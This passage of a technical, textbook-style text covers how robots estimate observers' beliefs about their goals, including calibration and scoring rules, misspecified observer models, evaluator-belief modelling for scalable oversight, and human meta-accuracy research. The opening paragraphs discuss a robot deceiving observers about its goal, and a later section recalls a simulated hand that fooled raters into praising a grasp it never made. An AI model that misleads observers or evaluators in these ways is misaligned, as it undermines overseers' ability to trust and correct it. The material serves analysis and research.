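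There is an exception when the robot exaggerates. After a swerve, an observer who had expected B might give a probability of 0.35 to M⁰, Sreedharan and colleagues' term for the possibility that none of the listed explanations is right. If the observer knew that the robot was trying to show its goal with one of these three moves, that probability would fall to 0.12. The swerve would then seem much less strange, so the robot could exaggerate more.

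If the observer suspects deception, the extra level of inference reverses their conclusion. The swerve meant to reveal A now convinces the observer that the robot is going to B. Miura and Zilberstein give a similar example and point out that most models of goal inference assume that the agent doesn't know anyone is watching. A planner that relies on this assumption to deceive someone may fail as soon as that person notices the deception. A suspicious observer will also believe an honest robot less when the robot tries harder to make its goal clear.

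A robot can allow for observers who reason at different depths by adding a suspicious observer to its list of types, with the probabilities from the table worked out in advance. If this type starts with a weight of 5% and a neutral, trusting type has the other 95%, the answer "it is going to B" after a swerve towards A raises the suspicious type's weight to 44%. Someone who had expected B from the start could give the same answer, so the robot would need that type on the list as well. A later move could then separate them, because another swerve towards A should persuade the observer who expected B that the robot is going to A, and make the suspicious observer even surer of B.

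## Whether the estimates can be trusted

A program can carry out all of these calculations correctly and still be wrong about what the observer believes. This is hard to check because the observer's belief is hidden. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can see the next day whether it rained, but a robot that puts an observer's belief in A at 0.42 can see only what the observer says or does because of that belief.

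The most direct way to check the agent's estimates is to ask observers how likely they think each goal is. But people tend to give round numbers, may be polite about a robot they find clumsy, and may start to consider a goal only because the question mentions it. Researchers can instead have them bet on what the robot will do next, which gives them a reason to answer carefully and honestly. However, people who dislike risk may state probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. Observers can also predict the next move without giving any numbers, but a single prediction doesn't show how confident they are. The prediction also depends on how they think the robot plans, not only on the goal they attribute to it.

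Researchers can also give participants a belief and check whether the program identifies it. When Brooks and Szafir did this, 45.2% of their program's identifications were correct. This check doesn't rely on self-reports. But a belief that someone has just learned and passed a test on is probably clearer than one they formed in a corridor, and everything Brooks and Szafir taught was true. In a stricter test, researchers would tell half the participants that a robot going to A was going to B, then check whether the program identified the false belief.

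These checks can give different results. Someone who says they are 90% sure that a robot will stop may still keep well away from it. The robot should give more weight to what this person does when it is trying to avoid a collision, and to what they say when it is deciding what to explain.

### Scoring an estimate

To compare stated probabilities with what happened, researchers need a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster the best average score for stating the probability it really holds. One example is the Brier score:

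penalty = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens with probability q, the average penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. The plain distance between p and the outcome is not a proper score. If observers say "B" 70% of the time, a program scored by distance gets its lowest average penalty by giving "B" a probability of 1. Surprisal is also a proper score, and its penalties for confident mistakes are much larger than the squared penalty's.

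The robot's estimate should be scored against the observer's response, not the robot's real goal. If a robot heading to A assigns a probability of 0.8 to the observer answering "B", and the observer says "B", the robot has made a good forecast about a mistaken observer.

A single answer tests only the mean of the robot's estimate. After the first veer to the left, the robot thinks it equally likely that the observer is 67% or 18% sure of A. Another robot might be certain that the observer is 42% sure. Both give the answer "A" a probability of 0.42, so they always get the same score. To tell them apart, the observer has to state a number, y, which the researchers can score with

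penalty = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

where x and x′ are independent draws from the robot's estimate. This rule, the *continuous ranked probability score*, is also proper. If the observer says 18%, the first robot gets a penalty of 0.12 and the second gets 0.24. The result is the same if the observer says 67%.

Scores combine several kinds of error. A *reliability curve* shows calibration alone. It groups forecasts with similar stated probabilities and plots each group's stated probability against how often the events happened. A calibrated forecaster's curve follows the diagonal.

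For example, a robot that asks the same question twice becomes too confident if everyone repeats their first answer and it counts both.

| Answer given twice | Robot's probability that the observer expected B | Share of these observers who did |
|---|---|---|
| "B" | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| "A" | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The curve through these points is flatter than the diagonal, which is the usual sign of overconfidence. The robot's average Brier penalty for guessing the observer's type is 0.25 before it asks anything. One answer, used correctly, reduces the penalty to 0.19. If the robot counts that answer twice, the penalty is 0.21, so it loses about a third of the improvement.

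An estimate can be well calibrated without being useful. A robot that meets equal numbers of both types of observer, and always gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.42, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the two types apart. A reliability curve also needs a lot of data. With 20 calibrated forecasts of 80%, the share that come true could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. With 400, it would usually be within about 4 points of 80%.

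Callaghan and colleagues' 2026 user study measured how much a second-order learner improved people's teaching. In the ERR@HRI 3.0 challenge, the score for predicting viewers' expectations measures how well the baseline ranked them, but a ranking stays the same if a program makes all its probabilities more extreme. Neither result shows whether the probabilities were right. A language model's probabilities for what someone believes need to be checked too, and picking the right answer in stories about false beliefs isn't enough to show that those probabilities are right.

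### Two observers with the same belief

Even a well-calibrated robot may be unable to tell why an observer holds a belief. The observer who expected B correctly judged the veer to the left to be twice as likely if the robot wanted A, and ended up 18% sure of A. Another observer might start at even odds but have the floor plan wrong, and give the veer a probability of 0.2 if the robot wants A and 0.9 if it wants B. Those probabilities favour B by 9 to 2, so this observer also ends up 18% sure of A.

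If the robot asks where it is going, both kinds of observer say "B" with probability 0.82, so the answer leaves their weights unchanged. Statisticians call such a problem *unidentifiable*, because different explanations predict the same data. Asking more people of the same two kinds at the same moment wouldn't help.

The difference matters for what the robot does next. Another veer to the left would raise the first observer's belief in A to 0.31 but lower the second's to 0.05. A robot that mistook the second observer for the first would keep veering left and make the misunderstanding worse. The table shows what the robot could learn from other evidence, assuming that the two observers are equally likely and that the robot can only veer left or go straight on.

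| Evidence | Expected B, reads the move correctly | Neutral, misreads the move | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the goal after the first veer | "A" with probability 0.18 | "A" with probability 0.18 | 0 bits |
| Ask about the goal before moving | "A" with probability 0.10 | "A" with probability 0.50 | 0.15 bits |
| Veer left again, then ask | "A" with probability 0.31 | "A" with probability 0.05 | 0.09 bits |
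| Go straight on, then ask | "A" with probability 0.07 | "A" with probability 0.64 | 0.29 bits |
| Ask which way it would have gone if it wanted A | "Left" with probability 0.80 | "Left" with probability 0.20 | 0.28 bits |

Going straight on is slightly more informative than the last question, but it may take the robot out of its way, and it makes the first observer even surer of B. The last question is only about how the observer reads the robot's moves, so the answer doesn't depend on what the observer expected beforehand.

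### Wrong assumptions about the observer

All this evidence helps the robot only if one of its observer models describes the person who misreads the robot. *Misspecification* means that none of them does. Some wrong assumptions do more harm than others, as *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows for a robot that learns what people want by watching them.

A *literal* person does what is best for the task, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions based on what the robot will infer from them, and so has a model of the robot's reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the robot has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person walks on the grass and the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that this is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

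Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. That probability falls to 33% if the robot assumes a literal person and to zero if it assumes a teacher. The table gives the robot's average Brier penalty in each case.

| Robot's assumption | The person is teaching | The person is literal |
|---|---|---|
| The person is teaching | 0 | 0.25 |
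| The person is literal | 0.06 | 0.17 |

A robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching it does no better than one that ignores the evidence and always assigns a probability of 50%. Wrongly assuming that the person is literal does much less harm.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds, though ties are possible, in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The robot that assumes it has a teacher responds to a teacher in the best possible way, so with teachers it does at least as well as the literal robot. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because teaching is meant to help it. With literal people, no robot does better than the literal one. The proof assumes that people who try to teach don't make things worse.

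Both robots were tested on recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Participants crossed a grid of tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them points. In half the conditions they were rewarded only for their own score, and in the other half they also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. From each path, the robots had to work out which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct.

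As the proof predicts, the robot did significantly worse when it mistook literal people for teachers than when it mistook teachers for literal people. But even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed a teacher did slightly worse than the one that assumed a literal person, though this difference was not significant. It had done better with simulated teachers, so the real ones must have behaved differently from the model.

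Some of the people in the teaching condition may not have been teaching much, since the teaching model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that proportion of teachers, the accuracy of the robot that assumed a teacher dropped by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop isn't enough to explain the result, because at 90% the robot that assumed a teacher should have stayed ahead. A mixture of the two models predicted people's actions much better, but it didn't help that robot infer the colours. Peltola and colleagues' search program did benefit from such a mixture, so whether a mixture helps seems to depend on the task.

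Milli and Dragan also show that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring why they do it. In their example, people have one of two hidden goals and make one of three moves, and the robot assumes that both goals are equally common. Over nine recorded cases, the better predictor gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, and the worse one gives them 0.148. (The paper prints an expression equal to 0.099 for the worse predictor, which would contradict the claim, but its data give 0.148.) The worse predictor infers the goals better because one goal is actually twice as common as the other, and its errors happen to offset the robot's wrong prior. With the right prior, the better predictor gives 0.148 and the worse one 0.128. A robot rarely has the right prior, so designers should test an observer model on the beliefs it has to infer as well as on the behaviour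 it predicts.

### What evaluators think an AI system did

Developers often train AI systems on human ratings of the systems' behaviour, and raters can misjudge what they see. In an early case, evaluators watching a simulated robot hand praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believes happened. The system could then treat the praise as a reward for grasping, as the evaluator intended.

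In their theory, a person values behaviour according to its features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw:

rating = Σ_f (how much of feature f the person believes is present) × (how much they value f)

The true value of the behaviour has the same form, but uses the features that are really present. If the system knows what the person believes about each example, it can use the ratings to work out how much they value each feature.

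One of the paper's examples involves a block of valid code with a flaw that the evaluator misses. Suppose other ratings have shown that valid code is worth 2 points to the evaluator, and they also give the flawed block 2 points. A system that assumed they had seen the flaw would conclude that they don't mind flaws, while one that accounted for their missing it would conclude only that it had no evidence about flaws. If the second system then showed them another valid block with a flaw they did notice, and they rated it −8, it could infer that a flaw is worth −10. This inference works even if the evaluator never notices the first flaw, as long as the system accounts for that.

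Lang and Forré use the term *ambiguity* for the differences in value that the ratings do not settle. They prove that no ambiguity remains if the real features of every possible behaviour can be built, by adding and subtracting, from what the evaluator believes about the examples. If evaluators never notice a problem in any example, their ratings may therefore not reveal it, however many the system collects.

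Nobody can specify exactly what an evaluator believes, so the paper also considers broader models. A broader model *covers* the true one if it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, the system can use it to infer the right values without knowing the true model. But a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more.

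In practice, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from inside a large AI model and simulating the evaluator with the same model, either by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version. They consider this the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt may change what the model writes without changing what it represents internally, so the simulated evaluator might still represent a flaw that a person would miss. The paper is purely theoretical, so how well any of this would work with real evaluators is unknown.

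### How well people judge what others think of them

People also have to estimate what others think of them, and psychologists call their success at this *meta-accuracy*. *Do People Know How Others View Them?* (Kenny and DePaulo, 1993) reviewed eight studies with 569 participants. In each study, people met or lived with several others, rated them, and guessed how the others had rated them. With this design, researchers can test separately whether people know how others see them in general and whether they know how one person's view differs from the rest.

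| What people tried to guess | Correlation for others in general | Correlation for a particular person |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of their traits | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| How much others liked them | 0.47 | 0.18 |

People knew fairly well how others generally saw them but could barely tell who saw them differently. They seem to have assumed that everyone saw them in much the same way. About 55% of the variation in their guesses reflected a general belief about how they came across, which closely matched how they saw themselves. Kenny and DePaulo conclude that people rely mostly on their view of themselves and hardly on other people's reactions. In robotics terms, this resembles an open-loop model with a single observer type.

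Such a method can give a correct estimate for the wrong reason. Socially anxious people in these studies expected others to think poorly of them, and two of the studies suggest that others did. But the anxious people could have expected this without noticing anyone's reactions.

People may be better at judging what someone thinks of them when they know that person well. Elsaadawy, Carlson and Borkenau (2024), in *Are some people more accurate than others about the unique impressions…*, studied 292 American students, whose friends and relatives rated them, and 208 German students in groups of four acquaintances. Some participants knew better than others what particular people thought of them, and these participants tended to assume that different people saw them differently. An earlier study of first impressions found no such differences. A robot that meets the same people every day may likewise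 gain more from a separate model of each observer than one that passes strangers.

These correlations don't measure calibration, because someone who always guesses two points too low can still have a perfect correlation. Elsaadawy and Carlson report that people do tend to underestimate how positively both new acquaintances and close contacts see them, partly because they project their own, more critical view of themselves onto others. Conversation does little to correct this. Boothby, Cooney and colleagues (2018), in *The Liking Gap in Conversations*, note that people often miss signs that someone likes them because they are busy planning what to say next.

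The comparison with robots is also loose because most of this research concerns personality. *How Well Do We Know How Others See Us?* (2026) reviewed 93 studies, most of which asked about traits and 60 of which used student samples. Beliefs about someone's intentions may be harder to guess. Lees, Young and Waytz (2022) point out that people judging a morally questionable act also consider the person's motives and the outcome, so guessing well how others see one's traits may not be enough to predict their judgment of the act.

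### Remedies for overconfidence

A robot can become very confident in the wrong observer model without detecting a problem. Suppose it considers only the neutral observer and the one who initially expected B, both of whom read its moves correctly, but the real observer is mistaken about the floor plan. The robot veers left four times. After each move it asks the observer where it is going, and the observer answers "B" every time. The robot is now more than 99% sure that the observer is the type that expected B, and it estimates that this observer now assigns A a probability of 0.64. The real observer assigns A a probability of about 0.002.

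The designer can add more types of observer to the robot's list. If the robot had given the observer with the wrong floor plan a starting weight of 5%, that weight would have risen to 43% after four answers and 77% after five. Adding types works well for mistakes the designer has thought of. But each new type takes weight from the others and may fit the same answers as one of them, as Lang and Forré's result on broader models would suggest.

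The robot can also reserve some weight for an "unknown" type, which covers observers unlike any on its list, just as M⁰ represents explanations of the robot that an observer hasn't thought of. Suppose this type starts at 5% and gives "A" and "B" a probability of 0.5 each. Its weight is only 6% after four answers and passes one half after seven. Vague predictions gain weight slowly because they never fit the data very well. When the unknown type has most of the weight, the robot learns that its models are wrong but not what the observer believes. It should then state its goal or ask an open question instead of continuing to veer left.

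*Tempered updates.* The robot can make each response count for less by raising its probability to a power η between 0 and 1:

w_new(m) ∝ w(m) × P(r | m)^η

In the example where everyone repeats their first answer, η = 0.5 gives the right result because two half-strength updates equal one full update. But if the two answers were independent, the robot would end up at 0.71 instead of 0.86. Designers can choose the η that brings the reliability curve closest to the diagonal for people whose data they haven't used. Tempering doesn't add anything to the list, so with the mistaken observer above it only delays the wrong conclusion.

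A reset like the one in Lee, Simmons and Admoni's particle filter helps when the observer has changed their mind or the filter has settled on an estimate too early. It also discards some of what the robot has learned, and a single careless answer could trigger it. If the robot restarts from the same incomplete list of hypotheses, it will probably make the same mistake again.

*Estimating the observer's noise level.* Some people answer carelessly, and a robot that allows for this won't give too much weight to a single mistake. But if its model of the observer is wrong, it can also mistake informative answers for careless ones. Suppose the robot considers only neutral observers and gives a 5% chance that this one answers at random. Four answers of "B" would raise that chance to 88%. The robot would then ignore the answers, even though they were consistent and showed exactly what was wrong with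 its model. An observer answering at random would name A about half the time, so the robot should look for a pattern in the answers before treating them as noise.

The robot can ask the observer what they expect and why, instead of working it out through a long chain of inference. The answer has the weaknesses of any self-report. If the robot asks only when it is unsure, it will never discover the cases in which it was confident and wrong. A few questions at random moments would give a fairer sample for checking its calibration, and the robot should record its own forecast before it hears each answer.
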